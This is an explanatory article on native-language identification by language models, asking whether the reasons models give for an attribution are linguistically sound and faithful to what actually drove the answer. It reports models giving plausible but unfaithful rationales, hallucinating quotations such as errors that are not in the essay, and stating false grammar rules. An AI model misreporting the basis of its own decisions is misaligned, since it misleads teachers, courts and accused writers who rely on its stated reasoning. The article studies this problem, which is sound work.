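# Language models' stated reasons for attributing a text by its style: are they sound, and are they faithful?

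## What models are asked to explain, and two ways an explanation can fail

Stylistic attribution means inferring who wrote a text, or what kind of writer did, from its style. One branch of it, native-language identification, infers a writer's first language from a text in a language the writer learned later. Large language models do this well, and when asked they give reasons in ordinary prose. Suppose a model reads an English essay, answers "Spanish" and gives three reasons: the writer spelled "student" as "estudent", wrote "related with reality" instead of "related to reality", and used the phrase "being on the risk", which looks like a literal translation of the Spanish *estar en riesgo*. This example combines an invented misspelling with two reasons from explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced when Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*,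 asked it to justify its answers.

A reader can ask whether the linguistic claims in such a list are correct, and whether the model's answer depended on these features or would have been "Spanish" without them.

### First languages and the traces they leave

Linguists call the language a writer grew up with the first language, or L1, and the later-learned language of the text the second language, or L2. The task relies on cross-linguistic influence, or transfer, in which a person's first language leaves traces in how they use the second. *Native Language Identification in Texts*, a survey by Goswami, Thilagan and colleagues (2024), distinguishes negative transfer, where a difference between the two languages leads to systematic errors, from positive transfer, where a similarity helps the learner.

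The traces that models cite are mostly in spelling, syntax and phrasing. For spelling, *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus* (Acharya, Liebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Arabic speaker who wrote "attande" for "attend". Arabic script normally leaves short vowels unmarked, and Arabic speakers are known to have difficulty choosing vowel letters in English. For syntax, one essay in Zhang and Salle's test set has "could serve as path for people", with no article before "path". Chinese has no articles. For phrasing, a Chinese speaker in Acharya and colleagues' corpus wrote "in the learning aspect" for "in terms of learning". This is a calque, a phrase translated piece by piece, here from a Chinese pattern that means "in the … aspect".

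The reasons in the opening case work the same way. Native Spanish words do not begin with *s* plus another consonant, so Spanish speakers tend to add an *e* before such clusters. Spanish also has *relacionado con*, literally "related with".

A trace need not be an error, though. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, measured the style of academic abstracts from 2015 and earlier, and found that Japanese, Chinese and Korean authors used articles less often, while French, German and Italian authors used more subordinate clauses. Every sentence in such an abstract can be correct, so an explanation that works by quoting phrases has nothing obvious to quote.

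Some clues come from a text's content rather than its language. Goswami and colleagues point out that Japanese writers are more likely than Italian writers to mention Tokyo or Kyoto, and a classifier can use this difference without learning anything about Japanese influence on English.

### The test essays, and how well models do on them

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of learner essays. The older one, *TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013), contains 12,100 essays that candidates wrote in 2006 and 2007 for the TOEFL, an English test for university admission. It has 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages: French, German, Italian, Spanish, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Telugu, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The essays average 348 words. Researchers normally test on a fixed set of 1,100 essays, 100 per language, where random guessing would score 9.1%.

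Each essay answers one of eight set questions. In the corpus that most earlier studies used, topics varied with first language, so a system could score well by recognising the topic. Blanchard and colleagues spread the topics as evenly as their supply of essays allowed, though the sixth question still has 157 essays by Spanish speakers and 12 by Italian speakers. They deliberately left differences in proficiency alone, arguing that these are a real characteristic of how each group writes. Only 15 of the German speakers' 1,100 essays received a low score, compared with 296 of the Arabic speakers'. Within this corpus, an essay with few errors is therefore weak evidence that the writer's first language is German, and an explanation that lists only grammatical quirks may leave out evidence the model used.

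TOEFL4 is the subset written by speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. Three of these languages are closely related, which makes the choice among the four harder. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, 2025) gives the subset's size as 440 essays, although four languages at 100 test essays each would make 400.

The newer collection comes from Write & Improve, a website where learners submit practice essays and get automatic feedback. Nicholls, Caines and Buttery (2024), in *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024*, gathered 5,050 sets of drafts from 2020 to 2022, by 766 learners with 22 first languages. The learners stated their first language in an optional questionnaire. Annotators marked and corrected the grammatical errors in the final essays, so researchers can compare a model's answers on the original and corrected versions.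 Attribution studies draw balanced samples from the corpus, such as 100 essays for each of the TOEFL4 languages or 50 for each of nine languages. These essays are shorter, averaging a little under 200 words.

The newer corpus is also less likely to have been in a model's training data. TOEFL11 has circulated among researchers for more than a decade, so a model may have been trained on its essays. Cambridge University Press & Assessment (2024), which publishes the newer corpus, asks researchers to use it only with models they host themselves or through services that keep no data for training.

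The best results on both collections are now above 90%. In 2023, GPT-4 reached 91.7% on the eleven-language TOEFL11 test zero-shot (without task-specific training or worked examples in the prompt), compared with 86.8% for a strong older system trained on learner essays and hand-designed linguistic features. In *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) report that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B reached 96.0% on nine of the TOEFL11 languages and 92.0% on Write & Improve essays by speakers of the same nine. They first masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words, so these clues cannot account for the scores. The Write & Improve essays were not public when Meta released the model, so memorisation is not a good explanation either.

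Accuracy varies with the model and the kind of text. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) asked models directly for the writer's first language in 450 Write & Improve essays in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*. GPT-4o got 88.9% right and the more recent Qwen3.6-Plus got 75.6%. Polished prose is harder. Utami and Sasano trained two open models for academic abstracts, and these scored 59% and 63% on abstracts from 2023 to 2025 when choosing among eight possible answers.

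Language models' ability to identify a writer's native language is not in dispute, at least for ordinary learner essays. But a model can name the right language and still give the wrong reasons for its choice.

### Sound, plausible, faithful

A stated reason is sound when the quotation is accurate, the feature is present (an alleged error really is an error), the claim about the author's first language is true, and the feature favours that language over the alternatives.

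The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues mention the use of "sensible" for "sensitive" as a false cognate (a misleading lookalike) from Italian *sensibile*. Italian speakers do make this mistake. But *sensible* in French and Spanish and *sensibel* in German also mean "sensitive", so the mistake is little evidence for Italian over the other three TOEFL4 languages. An explanation that offered it as the deciding clue would be unsound even though each statement in it was true.

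A model's reasons can be sound even if its answer is wrong. For example, a native Spanish speaker who has spent twenty years in Rome may write English with traces of Italian. A model that cites those traces and concludes that the writer's native language is Italian has given good reasons for a wrong answer.

Plausibility is separate from soundness and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how convincing an explanation is to humans. The "sensible" explanation would convince most readers, including many who know Italian. Language models produce plausible explanations easily. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training on human text, and then on human ratings of the output, rewards explanations that sound right to people, and that this may make models less likely to describe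 what they actually did.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model's answer depended on. Readers cannot judge it from the explanation alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process behind the answer. Researchers therefore estimate it through indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

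An explanation can get the linguistics right and still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on models that combine images and text, observes that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. An explanation can also be faithful but get the linguistics wrong. The table below gives four invented examples, one per cell, in which a model has to choose among French, German, Italian and Spanish and answers "Spanish".

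| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The explanation cites "estudent" and correctly describes the Spanish habit of putting an *e* before *s* plus a consonant. Once an experimenter corrects the spelling, the model switches to "Italian". | The explanation cites "estudent" and gives the same correct account. Correcting the spelling changes nothing. The model switches only when the experimenter deletes a mention of the writer's school in Madrid. |
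| **Unsound** | The explanation cites missing articles, as in "I bought car", and claims that Spanish has no articles. Spanish has them. But once the experimenter restores the articles, the model switches to "French". | The explanation quotes the error "informations", a word that appears nowhere in the essay. The model switches when the experimenter removes the signature "Carlos". |

The failure in the Madrid school example is the hardest to catch, because a reader who checks everything they can on the page will find that the quotation is accurate, the error is real and the account of Spanish is correct.

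This failure is also likely to be common, because linguistic and cultural clues tend to appear in the same essay. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues give the example of a German learner who writes about "making my Abitur", the German school-leaving examination. The phrase contains both kinds of clue: *Abitur* points to the German school system, and "making" copies the German verb *machen*. A model that chose German because of the examination could then cite the verb, or some German word order in the next paragraph, and its linguistic analysis would be correct. Essays by German speakers usually contain some German-influenced English, whether or not the model used it.

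The false claim about Spanish articles is less harmful to a reader who knows some Spanish. That reader learns what the model based its answer on, sees that it is a bad basis, and can discount the answer.

### Who needs which property

Language teachers usually know their students' first languages already, so they want the reasons for an attribution more than the attribution itself. Blanchard and colleagues suggest using native-language identification to tailor feedback to a learner's background. For that purpose the explanation has to be sound, meaning true of the learner's first language and the language being learned, and it hardly matters whether it describes what went on inside the model. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar point with a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The working 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is more useful to the student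 than a report of how the model got the answer, which might be memorisation. They conclude that students need plausible explanations. That standard seems too low for language teaching. A convincing but false rule about Spanish prepositions is worse than no rule, because the student will believe it.

A forensic linguist might use the same technique to narrow the field when nobody knows who wrote a threatening letter or a phishing message. Whether the linguist needs faithful reasons depends on how the model's output is used. If the reasons are only leads, which the linguist checks against the text and what is known about the languages, soundness is enough because the conclusion rests on the linguist's own analysis. If the model's verdict itself counts as evidence, the reasons must also be faithful, because otherwise a court may weigh reasons that played no part in the verdict. Uluslu, Kew and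 colleagues note that judges have long distrusted computational evidence whose reasoning nobody can scrutinise. An unfaithful explanation doesn't meet that objection, however fluent it is, because the model's actual reasoning remains hidden.

Faithfulness matters most to people accused on the strength of a text, such as a student suspected of handing in someone else's work. The accused can challenge an unsound reason by having an expert show that the quoted error is not an error, or that speakers of five other languages make it too. But if the explanation is unfaithful and the answer really came from a place name, the model will return the same answer even after the accused has refuted every stated reason. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They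 suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. In their study of edited essays, Uluslu and colleagues advise against using their own methods in forensic linguistics or to police academic integrity without extensive further safeguards.

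## Reading the explanations: are the quotations and the grammar right?

Anyone who has the essay and knows something about the two languages can check whether a stated reason is sound. Zhang and Salle produced the first large set of such reasons by having GPT-4 explain its answer for every essay in the TOEFL11 test set. They asked for two sections, "Native Language" and then "Reasoning", with examples from the text.

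The prompt shaped GPT-4's explanations. Zhang and Salle adapted it from their classification prompts, which cast the model as an expert in forensic linguistics and told it to use clues such as spelling errors, word choice, syntactic patterns and grammatical errors. GPT-4's reasons fell under those headings. A model following those instructions would give such reasons whatever its answer was based on, and the prompt did not ask it to mention a place name, even if it had used one. The order of the sections also matters, because language models write from left to right and GPT-4 had already named a language when it began to give reasons.

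Zhang and Salle read the explanations and found many plausible claims and some false ones. They did not count either kind, and left a proper evaluation to a future study by human experts. They published about a dozen examples. Ng (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Open-Source and Closed-Source Large Language Models*, added several more from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, using a small random sample of essays. An error rate can't be calculated from examples picked to make a point, but the examples do show what kinds of mistake occur.

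### Spelling

One of the essays in Ng's sample contains the phrase "condamn the acts". GPT-4 gave this as a reason for answering "French", because the French verb is *condamner*. This is about as good as a reason based on spelling can be, since the English verb is "condemn" and the writer's misspelling has an *a* where the French verb does.

GPT-4 gave a weaker reason in the same explanation. The writer had misspelled "antithesis" as "anthithesis", and GPT-4 also traced this to French, giving the French word as "anti-thèse". The correct French spelling is *antithèse*, which has no *h* after the first *t*, so French doesn't explain the extra *h*.

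In an example from Zhang and Salle, GPT-4 treated "affort", a misspelling of "effort", as a sign of Arabic. Its stated reason was that the writer had swapped "v" and "f", two sounds that many Arabic dialects do not distinguish. The misspelling is real, and the claim about Arabic is roughly right, since Standard Arabic has an *f* and no *v*. But "effort" has no *v* in it, and the writer got both *f*s right and only the vowel wrong. Arabic speakers do have trouble choosing English vowel letters, so the misspelling may well be evidence for Arabic, but not for the reason GPT-4 gave.

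Another explanation, for a German speaker's essay, lists three misspellings: "prooven" for "proven", "interest" for "interest" and "horizon" for "horizon". The last two pairs are identical. Perhaps the writer misspelled the words and GPT-4 corrected them while copying, or perhaps the essay had them right. Only the essay could show which. Zhang and Salle print this explanation among their ordinary examples of spelling evidence, not among the hallucinations, which suggests that readers easily miss such pairs. Ng found a similar case in which Llama 3 listed "easier" as a misspelling of "easier", in the same sentence as genuine errors such as "dificult".

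GPT-4 attributed the misspelling "prooven" to the German habit of doubling vowels, as in *Boot* (boat). German does double vowels, but its *oo* spells a long *o*, roughly as in English "boat", not the vowel in "proven". The misspelling more likely comes from English "proof" than from German.

### Why spelling is hard for a model that does not read letters

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into word pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number, so the model never receives the letters. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but the misspelling "youneg" becomes two, such as "you" and "neg". A model can detect an error from an unusual sequence like this. To report what the error is, it also needs information about how each token is spelled, which it can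 only have learned indirectly, in training. GPT-4 may have detected an odd form and then written out the usual one, which would explain why it gave "interest" as a misspelling of "interest". This is a guess, since Zhang and Salle could not examine GPT-4's internal workings.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) measures the underlying weakness with simpler questions about how often a letter occurs in a word and where it first occurs. GPT-4o got 89% of the counts right but only 65% of the positions, and Llama 3.3 70B got 62% and 34%. Position matters more here because describing a misspelling means saying which letter is wrong. Models did worse at locating a letter when it was inside a long word piece. The number of pieces in a word had little to do with whether they counted correctly.

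The results in *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), like those above, fit the idea that long pieces hide their letters, though they seem at first to contradict it. The study tested eight open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on counting the characters in a word. Accuracy was 97.7% for English words that formed a single piece and 46.2% for words of six or more pieces. Letting the models reason in writing first raised the lower figure to 75%. But words of six or more pieces are also long, so their length may explain the lower accuracy. At the same lengths, the models did better on random strings, which tokenizers cut into more and shorter pieces, than on English words.

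The strongest current models have mostly overcome the problem, at least for counting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six recent models on counting letters. Together they were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it, and the two Claude models made no mistakes either way. But *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models, even relatively recent ones from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

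A current large model should therefore give fewer reasons like the one about "interest". It is hard to say how many fewer, because counting the letters of one word in a question is easier than noticing a misspelling in a 350-word essay and copying it unchanged.

This is the easiest kind of mistake to catch, because a few lines of code can check that the quoted words occur in the essay and that the alleged error differs from its correction. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) use a similar check at the tutoring company Preply when preparing training data for a model that annotates learners' grammar. Their program rejects any annotation whose quoted words do not appear exactly in the learner's sentence.

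### Grammar

The grammar is harder to check with code. One Spanish speaker in Zhang and Salle's test set wrote "advantages of to make analogies". GPT-4 explained that Spanish infinitives can stand alone as nouns, and that the writer had carried this over by putting an infinitive after "of". English does need "making" here, and Spanish does use an infinitive after a preposition, as in *las ventajas de hacer analogías*. GPT-4's only mistake was to call "to make" a bare infinitive, a term for the form without "to".

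Slips like that have probably become rarer. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash made 6 mistakes when sorting 318 adverbial "-ing" clauses into their grammatical types.

GPT-4's reasoning about "my fist job" fails at almost every step. It listed the phrase under "misplaced adjectives" and explained that Spanish usually puts adjectives after the noun. The actual error is a missing *r*, and the adjective is correctly placed before "job". The rule about Spanish is generally true, but words like *primer* (first) normally come before the noun. GPT-4 gave the Spanish translation itself, *mi primer trabajo*, with the adjective before the noun, and still concluded that the writer's native language was Spanish.

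"Related with reality" is a subtler case. The phrase does copy Spanish *relacionado con*, but GPT-4 explained it by wrongly claiming that "to" and "with" both translate into Spanish as *con*, when "to" is usually *a*.

The explanation that Zhang and Salle print in full, as a typical response, has the same fault. It concerns a German speaker who wrote of "the consumer's responsibility to train itself". GPT-4 attributed the phrase to German's frequent use of reflexive verbs and said that a native speaker would write "train themselves". But "train themselves" is just as reflexive. The odd word is "itself", and the German pronoun *sich* explains it better, because it can mean "himself", "herself", "itself" or "themselves". GPT-4 also found German syntax in "they are fake, so why do we believe them anyway?", which is ordinary English.

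GPT-4 picked out three things a native speaker would not write ("affort", "related with" and "train itself"), named a language that could plausibly have caused each one, and then connected the two with a bad rule. A model could do this if it had learned which phrases go with which languages without learning why. If so, readers should trust the phrases and languages these explanations identify more than the rules they give.

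### Translated phrases

Models should be best at explaining calques, because checking one mostly means translating it back. In Ng's sample, a Chinese speaker wrote "There also have some countries have capital punishment". Chinese uses one verb, 有 (*yǒu*), for both "have" and "there is", so a Chinese speaker who translates it literally will write "have" in both places. GPT-4 correctly identified the verb and the mechanism. It then gave a second example of overusing "have", a sentence beginning "There are many for and against argument", which does not contain the word.

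The explanation of "being on the risk" as a translation of Spanish *estar en riesgo* is mostly right. The Spanish phrase exists, the usual English is "at risk", and *en* often corresponds to "on". But the Spanish phrase has no article, so it doesn't explain "the". GPT-4 kept the writer's misspelling "bussiness" when it quoted the sentence, so it could copy a misspelling accurately at least some of the time.

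An Italian speaker's "Is important understand" is a better match still, since it follows *È importante capire* word for word. Here, too, GPT-4 added a false generalisation, that Italian verbs do not take auxiliaries as English ones do, when Italian uses them all the time (*ho capito*, "I have understood"). The relevant difference is that Italian can leave out the subject "it". Spanish can too, so the phrase may not favour Italian over Spanish.

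GPT-4 tends to make mistakes about calques when the essay is good and there is little to find. Ng gives the example of a fluent text in which GPT-4 found no spelling or punctuation errors, but which it attributed to a Spanish speaker on the basis of several supposed translations. Ng went through the explanation with a native speaker of Spanish. GPT-4 had treated the article in "the European Union" as a Spanish habit, although English requires it. It had derived a use of "carries" from the Spanish verb *llevar* in the sense of "imply", a meaning the verb does not have. It had also traced "both … together" to a Spanish construction that the native speaker did not recognise as particularly Spanish.

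This example is worrying because Ng needed a Spanish speaker to refute it. An English reader can see that "the European Union" is correct. But the false claim about *llevar* sounds as authoritative as the true one about *condamner*, and most people who read only English can't tell which is true.

### One analysis checked from start to finish

Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, print Llama 3.1 70B's complete analysis of an essay. They had masked the essay by replacing each content word with a tag (N for noun, V for verb, J for adjective) and keeping the function words and punctuation. The model had to choose the writer's native language from Italian, Spanish, French and German. It answered "German" and gave five reasons.

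| Llama's claim about German | Words it quoted | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| The verb often follows the object, especially in subordinate clauses | "when i think about all this" | True of German subordinate clauses, but here the verb directly follows the subject, as English requires |
| Modal verbs such as *können* (can) and *müssen* (must) work differently | "N can also go by N" | An ordinary English use of "can", with no account of what the difference is |
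| Sentences are complex, with several subordinate clauses | "that it would be a J N … when less N V the N" | The clauses are there |
| Articles are often missing | "i think it is an J N" | The article "an" is there |
| Prepositions such as *mit* (with) and *von* (from) work differently | "N can also go by N, N and N" | German uses *mit* for travelling by train or car, so a literal translation would give "go with"; the writer correctly put "go by" |

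The reason about articles is wrong about the essay and misleading about German. German has definite and indefinite articles and uses them much as English does, with some exceptions, such as professions (*Ich bin Lehrer*, "I am teacher"). Llama offered one more example of a missing article, "N can also go by N". That phrase has no article, but it could stand for "people can also go by train", which needs no article in English, though the German equivalent has one (*mit dem Zug*). The tags do not show whether a noun is singular or plural, so in many places it is impossible to tell from the masked text whether an article is missing.

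The evidence supports only the reason about subordinate clauses. Uluslu and Schneider report that German speakers in this set of essays favour complex sentences with many relative clauses.

Masking makes the task much harder, so it would be unfair to judge Llama's explanations of normal essays by this one. But masking does not explain the mistake about articles. "An" is a function word, so it was still in the text, and Llama included it in the quotation that was supposed to show its absence.

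Uluslu and Schneider counted which features the model mentioned across its analyses. Word order and sentence structure came up most often, 491 times, followed by prepositions with 359. Articles and determiners came up 132 times. They report that many of the features match earlier research on learner English, including German speakers' liking for "there is" and for the impersonal "one", as in *man kann sagen* ("one can say"). They take this as a sign that the model can identify meaningful features, but allow that it may be doing something closer to retrieval, drawing on documents that describe such features. The article and word-order reasons in the printed example fit the retrieval reading better. A model that had learned a textbook's list of German influences could cite "word order" for any essay it took to be German, even if the essay's word order showed no such influence.

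### Smaller models

Ng's comparison suggests that small models give considerably worse explanations than large ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Ng used gave vague, repetitive explanations. It would mention "a mix of simple and complex sentences" or a limited vocabulary, often without quoting anything. Even when accurate, such remarks apply to most learners' essays, so they give no reason to prefer one first language to another. When the model listed real spelling errors, it tended to say only that they were typical of non-native writers.

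When Llama 3 did get specific, it was often wrong. It reported that an English essay contained the Japanese sentence ending *desu* and the "polite" particles *wa* and *ga*. None of these appeared in the essay, and *wa* and *ga* mark the topic and the subject of a sentence, not politeness. In another essay, it took subject-verb-object word order as a sign of Russian and called it less common in English, where it is the normal order.

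The model was also much worse at the task. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (Ng and Markov, 2024) reports that its accuracy on the TOEFL11 test was 56.8% with the prompt Zhang and Salle had used for GPT-4. Some of its bad explanations may simply be defences of wrong answers.

Training small models on labelled essays made them much more accurate. Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma improved from 13.6% to 90.3% on TOEFL11. But Ng found that the trained models could no longer explain their answers. When asked for reasons, they tended to return only the name of a language, which was all their training had rewarded.

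Small size alone does not seem to prevent a model from giving good explanations. Celikik and colleagues trained a model with only 0.8 billion parameters on annotations that included explanations of learners' errors. Human reviewers found about 95% of its explanations acceptable, about the same as for OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.4. The small model had an easier task than Llama 3, because it received a corrected version of each sentence and did not have to discuss first languages.

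### What expert raters have found

In several studies, experts have given high ratings to models' explanations of learners' errors. In *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023), language teachers judged 93.9% of GPT-4's explanations correct for German errors and 98% for Chinese errors. GPT-4 worked from pairs of original and corrected sentences, so it did not have to find the errors.

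Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, tested how well six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, find grammatical errors. The 15 test sentences contained 39 errors typical of the researchers' students. Two raters with postgraduate training in applied linguistics checked the output. GPT-5 identified and repaired all 39 errors, and the other models 38 each. The sample is tiny and the errors are common, but the result suggests that a current model is less likely to give a reason like "my fist job", which put the error in the wrong category.

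Preply's benchmarks are larger, and their results are less favorable to the models. Models had to name the grammatical concept in a learner's utterance, quote the exact words and judge whether the learner had used it correctly. On a sample of everyday traffic, 88% of the concepts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol named matched the human annotation. The figure fell to 80% when the quoted words also had to match, and to 74% when the verdict had to match as well. Some of those misses must be trivial, such as a quotation one word too long. Still, naming a kind of feature is clearly easier than finding an instance of it and judging it correctly, and the Llama analysis went wrong on the harder part.

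Celikik and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of using one model to grade another. They first had GPT-5.5 judge the explanations, and it accepted 99% of those by the closely related GPT-5.4, compared with 94% or 95% of those by the two small models. After human reviewers audited the verdicts, the acceptance rate was about 95% for all three models.

A 95% rate of acceptable reasons is less reassuring for a list than for a single reason. If each of five reasons independently has a 95% chance of being acceptable, there is only a 77% chance that all five are acceptable.

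None of these raters judged a claim about where an error came from. To explain "related with" to a teacher's satisfaction, a model may only need to state that English uses "to" here. For native-language identification it must also get the Spanish right, which takes knowledge of a second language. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the facts about English and Kiswahili that a primary-school teacher needs. The best models scored above 90% in both languages, but the small model Qwen3.5 9B scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili. Small models' claims about less widely documented first languages therefore deserve more suspicion than their claims about Spanish or German. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply the facts it was tested on, as Lelièvre and colleagues stress. GPT-4, for example, correctly wrote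 *primer* before *trabajo* in the middle of an argument that relied on the opposite order.

### What reading cannot settle

Even a reason that passes every check, as "condamn" does, may not have influenced the answer. GPT-4 could have answered "French" because of a place name elsewhere in the essay and still given the same explanation.

Uluslu and Schneider warn that models often name the language first and then construct a plausible explanation. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the model could be inferring the language from the errors or settling on a language and then finding errors that suit it. Some of the bad reasons look as if they were produced the second way. Someone who had already decided on Spanish, and needed a Spanish rule to attach to a phrase, might well cite the adjective order in "my fist job", which would not otherwise lead anyone to Spanish.

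Even so, a bad reason does not prove that the feature had no effect on the answer. "Affort" may have pushed GPT-4 towards Arabic through a learned association between Arabic speakers and that sort of vowel error, and the explanation about *v* and *f* may be a wrong account of a real influence. One could test this by correcting the spelling and seeing whether the answer changed. The test is worth running because Uluslu, Kew and colleagues found that misleading hints, such as names and places, easily changed models' answers even when the prompt included an instruction to disregard them.

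## Checking the cited features against learner corpora

A sound reason has to favour the chosen language over the alternatives, and missing articles often don't. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi have no articles, and Turkish has only an indefinite one. Derkach and Alexopoulou (2023), in *Definite and indefinite article accuracy in learner English*, examined 660 texts by learners with four first languages. The Chinese and Russian speakers, whose languages lack articles, used English articles less accurately than the German and Brazilian Portuguese speakers. So if a model reads "I bought car" and answers "Chinese, because Chinese has no articles", its reason is true but would also support Japanese.

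The strength of such a reason depends on how often speakers of each language produce the feature, which researchers can count in learner corpora.

### What a missing article is worth

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses about the writer:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | first language is A) ÷ P(evidence | first language is B)

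A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help to choose between A and B. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese speakers leave out 20% of the articles English requires, Japanese speakers 18% and French speakers 4%. One missing article then favours Chinese over French by a ratio of 20 ÷ 4 = 5, but Chinese over Japanese by only 20 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.1. A missing article is therefore a good reason to choose Chinese over French, but almost worthless as a reason to choose Chinese over Japanese.

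Real figures are less clear-cut. Wong and Dras (2009), in *Contrastive Analysis and Native Language Identification*, ran an automatic grammar checker over 490 student essays from the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE), 70 for each of seven first languages. Among other things, they counted determiner errors, which include both missing and superfluous articles. The table gives the average rates of these errors. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for Chinese over each other language for an essay with 10 such errors per 100 words. I calculated these ratios from Wong and Dras's averages and standard deviations, assuming that the rates within each group form a bell curve.

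| First language | Articles | Determiner errors per 100 words | Ratio for Chinese over this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | none | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chinese | none | 7.8 | – |
| Bulgarian | definite only | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| Japanese | none | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| Russian | none | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Spanish | both | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| French | both | 6.9 | 1.7 |

If all seven languages are equally likely beforehand, each has a probability of 14%. The errors in this essay raise the probability of Chinese to 17% and Czech to 19%, so an explanation that cited them as a sign of Chinese would rely on evidence that slightly favours Czech. The Russian speakers' rate is also surprising, because it is close to the French speakers' even though Russian has no articles.

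These ratios are probably too close to 1. Wong and Dras checked a sample by hand and found that 48.2% of the determiner errors the checker flagged were false alarms, such as "some money" in a correct sentence. They saw no sign that false alarms were more common for any one language, so the checker mostly added noise. A more accurate count would probably separate Chinese from French more clearly, but it would help less with Chinese and Japanese, whose averages are almost the same.

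Crosthwaite (2016), in *L2 English Article Use by L1 Speakers of Article-less Languages*, compared essays by speakers of Mandarin, Korean and Thai, three languages without articles, and found that the Mandarin speakers made the fewest article errors. If the choice is among those three languages, a missing article is therefore evidence against Mandarin.

Wong and Dras also tested two predictions based on textbook comparisons of the languages. Chinese and Japanese verbs do not agree with their subjects, so speakers of these languages should write phrases like "the situation become worse" more often. Their average error rates were the highest of the seven groups, but the differences among the groups were not statistically significant after adjusting for essay length. Chinese nouns also don't normally change form in the plural, which should lead to phrases like "many negative image". Yet Chinese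 speakers made such errors at the same rate as French speakers, 0.3 per 100 words. Wong and Dras suggest that this may be a developmental error, one that learners make because English is complicated, whatever their first language. A model that attributed a text to a Chinese speaker by citing "many negative image" and the lack of plurals in Chinese would describe both the phrase and the language correctly, but these figures would not support its reasoning.

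### What trained classifiers pick out

Before language models, researchers looked for discriminating features by training classifiers on essays whose writers' first languages they knew. Koppel, Schler and Zigdon (2005), in *Determining an author's native language by mining a text for errors*, counted 185 types of error along with function words and letter sequences, and fed the frequencies to a support vector machine. Their system chose correctly among five first languages about 80% of the time. Berti, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Unravelling Interlanguage Facts via Explainable Machine Learning*, illustrate the method with just two features. Each essay is a point on a plane, where the frequency of one feature gives its horizontal position and the frequency of the other gives its vertical position. Training finds a line that separates the essays of one group from those of the other. With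 thousands of features, the same arithmetic finds a surface in a higher-dimensional space.

The arithmetic of a linear classifier is simple enough to do by hand. Training gives each feature a weight *w*, and the score of an essay is

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each *x* is how often a feature occurs in the essay and *b* is a constant. Malmasi and Dras (2014), in *Language Transfer Hypotheses with Linear SVM Weights*, trained one such classifier for each of the eleven TOEFL11 languages, setting that language against the other ten. A feature with a large positive weight is one that the group overuses, and a large negative weight marks one that the group underuses.

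In their results for Spanish, "that" as the subject of a verb and "this" before a plural noun have high positive weights, while "these" before a plural noun has a high negative one. Suppose, for illustration, that the three weights are +0.4, +0.9 and −0.6, and that *b* is −1.0. An essay with two subject "that"s and one "this actions" scores 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.7, so it is classified as Spanish. Correcting the phrase to "these actions" changes the score to 0.8 − 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the essay is no longer classified as Spanish. A list of these contributions is a faithful explanation because the score is just their sum plus *b*. A reader can calculate how any correction would change the score from the weights alone.

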